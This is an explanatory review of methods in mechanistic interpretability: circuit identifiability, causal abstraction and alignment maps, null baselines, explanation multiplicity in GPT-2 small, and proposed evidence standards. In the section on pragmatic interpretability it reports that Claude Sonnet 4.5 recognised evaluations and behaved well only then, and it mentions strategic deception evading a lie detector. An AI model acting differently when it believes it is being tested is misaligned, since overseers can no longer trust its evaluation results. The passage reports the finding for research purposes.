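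A false explanation does poorly on this measure, however few parts it has, because the shortcut it suggests won't yield a good guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to shorter proofs and better guarantees. The measure's weakness is that a proof has to cover the small interactions that an ordinary explanation ignores, and large networks with features in superposition have a great many of them. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

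### When a count is about the model

Suppose a feature's direction covers four neurons equally, with entries (½, ½, ½, ½). Someone who counts neurons will report four components, while someone who counts features will report one. They will still agree on every activation and every output. They will also agree on the effect of removing a component, provided they describe it in the same terms. Silencing one neuron removes a quarter of the signal along the feature's direction, and removing the feature removes all of it.

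Three other directions at right angles to the first also use the same four neurons, for example (½, ½, −½, −½). A network that uses all four directions has four features and four neurons. But on an input where only one feature is active, all four neurons are active, so the claim that "only one thing is active" is true only of features.

Some ways of dividing a network into units reflect its computation better than others. A feedforward block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so dividing the block into neurons corresponds to something the network does. Dividing a residual stream into its 768 coordinates does not, because an engineer could rotate them all, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream, and get a model with the same outputs. Information that occupied 40 coordinates before the rotation might occupy a different number afterward, but it would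 still take up the same number of independent directions.

Attention heads lie somewhere between these cases. Each head computes its own attention weights, but a network can divide one job among several heads. The second layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has six heads, and the decomposition found 386 subcomponents in its attention matrices. None of the subcomponents that determine where the heads attend belonged to a single head. One pair seems to make several heads attend to recent tokens. This behaviour involves several components if we count heads, but two if we count subcomponents.

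The best sign that a count reflects the network is that it stays about the same when researchers change things that shouldn't affect it. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different criterion from the one that gave 10,000), and accuracy hardly changed. When they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. Saying that the model has 32,000 features would therefore describe the size of the dictionary. The stable subcomponent count is better evidence about the model, though it could still partly reflect the penalties the researchers chose for training.

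Counts can also be compared when the units, prompts and required faithfulness are the same. If it takes 26 heads to preserve 87 percent of one behaviour and 90 heads to preserve 87 percent of another, the second behaviour depends on more heads. But the second procedure isn't necessarily more complicated, because the network may have more copies of the same part, like the redundant rotations in Schiffman's small networks.

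## Can the evidence single out one mechanism?

Suppose a small model answers yes-or-no questions using two attention heads, A and B. Each head finds the right answer and sends a signal to the last position if that answer is "yes". The model outputs "yes" if at least one signal arrives and "no" otherwise. Removing either head alone changes none of the model's answers, because the other still sends the signal. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's answers will find two, one containing only A and the other only B.

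A preference for fewer parts can't choose between the two circuits, since each has only one head. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a formal version of this example and draws a more general conclusion from its symmetry. Swapping the two heads would leave the model unchanged, so any standard of simplicity, whether it counts heads or bits, must rate the two circuits equally unless it favours one head from the start.

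An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated criteria leave no other explanation standing. The term comes from statistics, where it applies to parameters that the data could determine uniquely. The model's ordinary answers don't make its circuit identifiable, but an experimenter can get better evidence by putting a "yes" signal into one head when the right answer is "no":

| | Ordinary questions | "Yes" signal put into A | "Yes" signal put into B |
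|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Right answers | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Circuit with A only | Right answers | "Yes" | "No" |
| Circuit with B only | Right answers | "No" | "Yes" |
| Circuit with A and B | Right answers | "Yes" | "Yes" |

Only the circuit with both heads matches the model throughout, so the smallest circuits are wrong in this case. The completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues used would also reject them, because the A-only circuit stops working when A is removed, but the full model still works without A.

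"Head A is enough" and "head B is enough" are both true. A conflict arises only if someone adds that A, or B, is *the* mechanism. We also knew in advance which interventions would help in this example. Researchers have to find those interventions in a large network, where spare pathways may work only in certain contexts.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The tests in the table apply to circuits. *Causal abstraction* extends the same idea to algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

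*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (S₁) and whether the second pair matches (S₂), then answers "yes" if S₁ and S₂ are equal.

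To find out whether a network works this way, researchers use *interchange interventions*. These are a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations hold S₁:

1. Take a base input, such as "pp qr". Its first pair matches and its second does not, so the right answer is "no".
2. Take a source input, such as "st uu". Its first pair does not match and its second does, so the right answer is again "no".
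3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give S₁ the value it has for the source. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm answers "yes".
4. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the chosen activations with those from the source, and see whether the network also answers "yes".

Neither input has the answer "yes" on its own, so a match can't come from simply copying the source's answer. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the proportion of such trials in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Causal abstraction itself requires more than a high score on a sample of trials. For every permitted intervention i on the network, it must be true that

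τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i),

where τ translates the network's state into values such as S₁ and S₂, and ω translates the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely store a value like S₁ in its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function φ that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to S₁. They swap these coordinates between the two runs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In 2024, Geiger and four co-authors found no sets of neurons that held S₁ and S₂ in a network trained on the task, but the network matched the algorithm after they rotated the activations. They found the rotation with *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. The search optimises the same quantity that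 researchers report as evidence, so a high score means little unless it comes from examples the search didn't use.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to search the candidate explanations systematically. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned two-input XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways, which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for the two cases where XOR gives 1, which are the first input being 1 without the second and the second being 1 without the first.

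Méloux and colleagues followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- *Circuit first*: they ran every possible circuit on its own, kept those with perfect accuracy, and looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.
- *Algorithm first*: they took candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that would match the algorithm's steps with an IIA of 100 percent. They tested only two of the 56 algorithms on their list. Both passed, and there were 159 ways to map their steps onto the network.

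As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping under the second. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

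These totals overstate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with redundant parts might run the algorithm in both places, just as the two heads both find the answer. The two algorithms that passed are harder to reconcile because their steps differ, but a network might compute the intermediate values of both.

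It is also uncertain how far the problem extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They had expected this, because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations too. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

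### When the map does the work

Alignment maps add another source of freedom. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the central result is a proof that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
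- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because each input produces different activations. A flexible enough map can use them to identify the input and assign the values the algorithm would have for it. After a swap, the map can output an activation that makes the remaining layers give the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm's steps, and the network does little more than produce the output.

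Geiger and colleagues describe a simpler case in which a map supplies a step that the system lacks. A circuit for the task with two pairs works out whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects at once. It never works out whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when those two results agree, so a map can combine them into a new coordinate that behaves like the missing S₂. To change S₁ without changing this S₂, an experimenter would have to alter how the circuit computes its final answer, which is a much larger change than overwriting a value.

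Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The algorithm first decides whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the name accordingly. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100 percent in models whose parameters were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. Linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on examples that were not used to train the maps, so testing on more examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

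Allowing only linear maps prevents this trivial success, but it also makes researchers miss any step that the network encodes non-linearly. This is the dilemma in the title. It is unclear how serious it is for language models. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but they know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable encoded this way. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix as evidence of non-linear encoding. But a linear map can isolate the few directions that contain the helix, so researchers using only linear maps could still find it.

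Philosophers have met this difficulty before. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, the requirement is trivial to meet. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem shows that adding this causal requirement is still not enough when the mapping is unrestricted.

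Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still allow unrestricted maps in a minimal definition of "implementing" an algorithm. In their view, such a map gives an experimenter real control over the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs, and for that the map has to be constrained. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing S₁ with S₂ should also be able to solve it with pairs of arrows. We can expect the same of a network if the map has located where the network encodes sameness, but not if the map has only learned to recognise familiar inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

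This is a good reply because it replaces a dispute about which maps are natural with a test on new inputs. Researchers still have to decide which maps to try, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and networks and between tasks. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the structure from linguistics, for example from rules of vowel harmony. That would shorten the list of algorithms worth testing, but an unrestricted map could match a network to those algorithms too.

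### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. A scan contains so many measurements that some will correlate with anything by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

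*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Researchers applied a method to a network with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and still got an explanation. Saliency maps looked plausible, and researchers could decode information from the activations with probes. *Sparse autoencoders*, which represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary, produced features that seemed interpretable. The paper also includes causal methods, based on results by Méloux and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues.

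One remedy is to run the same method on many random versions of the network and see whether the real one scores higher. If B is the number of random versions, the probability of so high a score by chance is at most about

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 random versions, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Three experiments used this test:

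- Probes on BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive. They beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish the trained model from the random ones.
- Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on random ones only in the middle layers. The vectors for the words already carry much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers.
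- Probes on Pythia-160m predicted where places are on the map. The vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. In the last layers, the trained model did significantly better than versions with random layers.

Random guessing is therefore too weak a comparison, because beating it may show only that the input contains the information. But beating random versions of the network rules out only one alternative. In the two-head model, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B would both pass this test.

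The larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, including what would happen under various interventions, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest

L(e) = average, over the questions q, of the error between e's answer to q and the network's.

In this scheme, IIA is 1 − L, where the questions are interchange interventions and an error is any trial in which the algorithm and the network disagree. Four things can go wrong. A different sample of prompts might give a different estimate. Even the best permitted explanation might fit badly. Several explanations might fit equally well. Or the score might measure something other than what is claimed, as when someone cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

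More prompts help with the first problem but not with the third, which is a failure of identifiability and has two sources. If the researcher permits too many explanations, a narrower class may help. If the network has several pathways that are each sufficient, as the two-head model does, the researcher needs more varied interventions. Adding questions never increases the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly, so asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation identifiable. Narrowing the class can leave a single explanation, but the restriction is then an assumption. For example, a researcher who permits only circuits without head B will always find head A, even though head B is also sufficient.

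The scheme makes very different methods easier to compare, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The claim that all the collected failures share one root cause, non-identifiability, goes too far. The probes for film reviews, for instance, failed because of two mistakes with simpler remedies: the comparison was too weak, and being able to read a concept from activations was taken to show that the network computes it.

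### Thousands of circuits for one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the ambiguity in the language model GPT-2 small, on the same task of completing a sentence with the indirect object. The EU's AI Act motivated the work. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and such a document is of little use if another competent analyst would have written a contradictory one.

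Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective used to search for a circuit;
- what replaces the activations outside the circuit;
- how to corrupt the prompts used for comparison;
- the measure of faithfulness;
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software, and Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take part.

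Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, and the second most common (28.5 percent) attributed it to late layers and few components. Fixing the measure of faithfulness reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but the statements still differed in 59.4 percent of pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1 percent. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often than the discovered ones, so the searches do find something about the model.

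Perhaps the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues changed the statistics of the input while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. Mahale tested this possibility by checking whether pairs of circuits produced correct answers on the same examples. They agreed on 60 percent of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

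That conclusion is too strong for the smallest circuits. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and these were right about half the time. If two circuits perform near chance, their successes will be unrelated whatever mechanism they came from. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the largest circuits, whose accuracy reached 95 percent. This is better evidence for Mahale's view, but it depends on the few examples that these circuits get wrong, and ablating the rest of the model might cause those errors. The test shows that an analyst can't swap one circuit for another and expect the same mistakes, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task.

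The study covers one model and one task, and 52 percent of the circuits that met the threshold came from a single measure of faithfulness, because most candidates failed the others. The exact rates might be quite different elsewhere. The contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers" is more worrying than any particular rate, because a reader who saw only one of the two statements could not know about the other.

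### More evidence, equivalent explanations or usefulness

Researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm can treat the surviving explanations as a reason for more experiments. They are in a much better position than neuroscientists because they can record and change any activation, which should let them resolve some ambiguities. For example, isolating one circle of GPT-J's number helix could help tell the Clock from the Pizza, since only the Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify on causal grounds whatever it leaves out.

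Researchers may still be unable to narrow the list to one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a neural network, only the summary is ambiguous, because the complete trace of the arithmetic is the same whichever explanation a researcher prefers. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, someone who thinks there is one true algorithm has the most reason to care about identifiability, because without it they can't tell from the evidence which algorithm that is.

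Others accept a class of equivalent explanations and try to define equivalence. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence with a score called *Congruity*. They make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. Then they measure how often the model's activations are closer to those of its variants than to those of a second model. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, because the second model then looks like another variant.

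Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that checked whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same program had high scores when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected the broader similarity among sorting programs. On the indirect object task, models from the same family had high scores (averaging 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other), but the average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

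The method could save a lot of work, because if a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers need to explain only the small one. But a high score doesn't identify the shared interpretation. For pretrained models, the variants also depend on a circuit already found, so the score may be unstable too if the choice of circuit is as unstable as Mahale reports. Sun and Toneva can't explain why two Pythia models scored higher than expected against particular GPT-2 models.

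Equivalence also depends on the purpose. The A-only and B-only circuits are equivalent for predicting the two-head model's ordinary answers, but not for predicting what happens when a signal goes into A. If ordinary answers are the only evidence, the accurate report is that either head is sufficient, which is more informative than naming one at random.

A third group asks only that explanations help people predict and control a model. This view came up in a dispute about interventions on part of an activation. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such an intervention can change the output by activating a *dormant pathway*, one that plays no part in the model's normal operation. The resulting explanation predicts what the intervention does but misrepresents how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other arguments, that such an explanation still lets people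 predict and control the model. Both positions can be right, because the choice of pathway may not matter to someone steering a model, even though it matters for explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

Usefulness is a stricter standard than it sounds if people test explanations on the uses they have in mind. For example, an engineer who wants the two-head model to stop outputting "yes" might read that head A is the mechanism and remove it, but the model would still output "yes".

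## What should be shown before a mechanism is claimed?

Suppose a researcher studies how a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and concludes that one attention head "retrieves the capital city". Several processes would fit that description. The head might pass on the country, with later layers finding the capital. Earlier layers might already have found the capital, in which case the head only copies it to the last position. Or the head's own matrices might turn "France" into "Paris". One kind of experiment usually isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

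In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed standards of evidence for claims about mechanisms. These standards help readers judge whether a mechanistic explanation is true, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions determine which explanations count as mechanistic.

### Six tests

The proposals differ in detail but draw on much the same tests, each of which guards against a particular mistake.

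- *Necessity*: removing the component makes the behaviour worse. Without this test, a researcher may credit a component whose activity accompanies the answer but doesn't affect it.
- *Sufficiency*: the component or circuit can produce the behaviour without normal input from the rest of the model. If it can't, the explanation has left something out.
- *Held-out inputs*: the result also holds for prompts that played no part in finding it. Otherwise it may be luck.
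- *Null baselines*: the method gives a clearly weaker result where there is nothing to find, for instance in a network with random parameters. Otherwise the result may come from the method.
- *Stability*: the result survives a new random seed or a different but equally reasonable search. If it doesn't, it may reflect the analyst's choices.
- *New predictions*: the explanation implies the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run yet, and the outcome is as predicted. This guards against explanations that researchers have adjusted to fit results they already knew.

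*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for shared standards. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and develop guidelines from these discussions.

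One short checklist, offered as a first example, covers causal tests, held-out and counterfactual inputs, and null baselines. It also includes evaluating an explanation on random or complete samples of the data and reporting the cases where it fails, so that researchers can't show only favourable examples. Other recommendations each apply to a single method. Researchers who use activation patching should try several sets of prompts, because the choice of corrupted prompt can change the outcome. Those who claim that a feature represents a concept should check whether the feature stays inactive on some examples of that concept.

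Lan and colleagues also discuss a minimality condition for circuits. For every part k of a circuit C, it must be true that

mismatch(C without k) > mismatch(C),

where the mismatch is the difference between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. This sounds reasonable, but it gives the wrong verdict on the model in which heads A and B each signal "yes". The circuit with both heads is the right one, yet removing A from it changes none of the ordinary answers, so it fails. The circuit with only A passes. The version of minimality that Wang and colleagues used avoids this mistake because it allows an experimenter to remove B before testing A. A checklist therefore has to specify each test in some detail, and "we tested for minimality" could refer to either version.

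### Four axioms for a complete procedure

Lan and colleagues' recommendations can apply to a claim about a single head. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set requirements for an explanation of a whole computation. They treat the explanation as a series of steps, each matched to a part of the network. One function translates activations into the values that the steps work with, and another translates those values back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms, at least approximately:

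- *Prefix equivalence*: if we run the network up to a given stage and translate its activations, we get the same values as by carrying out the explanation's steps up to that stage.
- *Component equivalence*: if we give a single step the translated input of its part of the network, it produces the translated output of that part.
- *Prefix replaceability*: if we carry out the explanation's steps up to a given stage, translate the result into activations and let the rest of the network run on them, the final answer stays the same.
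- *Component replaceability*: the final answer also stays the same if we replace a single part of the network with its step.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an earlier explanation of a network that does modular addition and to a transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes a formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)" true. They concluded that the transformer first parses the formula and then tries the possible values for the letters. If this is right, the activations after the parsing stage should translate into the formula's clauses, and activations built from those clauses should make the rest of the network produce its usual answer.

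The equivalence axioms show that the right values are present in the activations, while the replaceability axioms show that the network can use them. Both are needed, since a network might contain a parsed formula that its later layers ignore. Testing each part separately also helps locate errors, because an early mistake can spoil the results of every later step.

The axioms and the checklist both require interventions as well as observations. Palumbo and colleagues check the axioms statistically on a test set, which serves the same purpose as the checklist's held-out inputs. Neither group treats passing as proof. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and Lan and colleagues warn that a study that passes a checklist may give a false sense of rigour.

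The axioms are stricter about the procedure, because every step must fit with the others, but they don't replace null baselines or stability tests. If the translating functions are flexible enough, they could perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, as Sutter and colleagues showed for causal abstraction.

### Reporting how many analyses agree

Mahale, whose thousands of circuits for one task in GPT-2 small often led to contradictory statements, proposes a way to report stability. An analyst first lists every choice that a competent person could defend, with a citation for each option. A published program then turns each resulting circuit into a claim. Mahale rules out using a language model for this step. Finally, the analyst calculates

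π* = (number of analyses that support the most common claim) / (number of analyses that produced a claim).

If an organisation accepts a tolerance of α, the claim passes when π* is at least 1 − α. Mahale's most common statement has 41.1 percent support, so it would pass only at a tolerance of at least 58.9 percent. The analyst must also report how often each option failed to produce any circuit.

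Mahale designed the procedure for documents that companies file with regulators, who could apply it without deciding which analysis is correct. Its weak point is the list of choices. An analyst could raise π* by listing only methods that are likely to agree, even if every listed option requires a citation. The methods on a fair list can also agree on something false if they all share a flaw. The measure is more useful as a warning, because a low value shows that another competent analyst might well have reported a different result.

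### What do published papers disclose?

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) is about the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. In activation patching, for example, a researcher may assume that the circuit includes every pathway that affects the answer, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification, and a high faithfulness score does not test all of these assumptions.

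Work on sparse autoencoders often assumed, without saying so, that the method recovers the model's own basic features. In 2025, Patrick Leask and seven co-authors compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, which casts doubt on that assumption. If the earlier papers had stated it, readers would have known which conclusions depended on it.

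Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing to find out how common the problem is, with one person coding them all. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The coder found no test that could have refuted the causal claim, but three papers included a partial analysis of what would happen if an assumption failed. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so partially. The two that did separate them were mainly about the failures of such scores.

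Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and say that the results are not an estimate for the whole field. They then had two people code 30 papers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, varied a good deal between questions:

| What the coders judged | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
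| Whether anything could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a score takes the place of assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Two coders checked the 30 papers, and neither found a section on assumptions in any of them. They counted 19 papers as using a score in place of assumptions under a strict rule for settling their disagreements, and 26 under a permissive rule.

Lin and Liu consider that last result the most robust, but it is the one their method was least able to establish. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, so they could tell whether an abstract mentioned assumptions but not whether the main text had a section about them. The audit of ten papers used the main texts but depended on one coder's judgment. The coder was sometimes severe, giving the indirect object study no credit for a test that could count against the claim, although Wang and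 colleagues had searched for their circuit's worst failures and reported them. The audits support the conclusion that well-known papers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but they do not show that the papers' claims are false or that the researchers never tested an assumption.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper which uses causal language should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
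2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what would happen if it failed, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

For the claim about capitals, a researcher who had patched the head's output would have to state the assumption that no later layer turns a country into a capital. Readers would then know what to check. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones.

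### Pearl's three rungs

A reader also needs to know whether the wording of a claim fits the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, approach this with a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from a lower rung can't by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

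- *Association*: do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse? A good prediction shows that a classifier can read refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal.
- *Intervention*: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? If it does, researchers can say that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new kinds of harmful prompt.
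- *Counterfactual*: on one particular prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? A positive answer applies to that prompt, and extending it to others takes further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues list common ways in which claims go beyond their evidence. Two of them bear directly on the head that supposedly retrieves capitals:

| Leap | Implied claim | What the evidence supports |
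|---|---|---|
| From existence to uniqueness | This is *the* circuit that causes the behaviour. | One circuit produces output that fits the behaviour, and other circuits may do so too. |
| From decodability to use | The model represents a concept and computes with it. | A probe can read the concept from the activations, but the model's computations may not depend on it. |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. The result depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use by convention without intending a strong causal claim. Joshi and colleagues accept this and do not conclude that half the findings are unreliable. Still, a reader who doesn't know the convention will take the stronger meaning.

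The boundary between the upper two rungs is less clear for neural networks than for people. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, but an experimenter can run the same prompt twice, changing one activation the second time, and compare the results exactly. So we can settle whether a particular head's output made a difference to a particular answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify what stays fixed during the change, and the harder cases involve concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had considered a request harmful, researchers need to know which activations amount to considering it harmful, and they can't learn that by rerunning the prompt.

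### Judging the work by its results

Some researchers think the field has put too much effort into complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025) presented the new approach in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now chooses a practical goal, tracks progress towards it with a *proxy task* (an objective test on today's models), and tries the simplest methods first.

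Their leading example is an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked better than features from sparse autoencoders, although the researchers understood little about how the model recognised tests.

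The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct a model's activations. In retrospect, the team found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

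Good results on a task still leave causal questions open. The 8 percent figure is evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 acts when nobody is testing it only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of being tested, rather than making it behave worse in general. Google DeepMind acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

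The two positions are closer than they sound, because the DeepMind team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The two sides still disagree about how much understanding to aim for. In the forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the long-term aim of finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over when models change. Neither side has a decisive record yet. The DeepMind team sees ambitious work as one bet among several and thinks researchers should judge it by results too.

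### Predictions and behaviour

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want explanations that can reveal faults ordinary tests miss. They require an explanation to be falsifiable, so that researchers can rely on it when repairing a model. It must also be reproducible, so that researchers can tell a suspected fault from noise, and predictive, so that people can anticipate failures.

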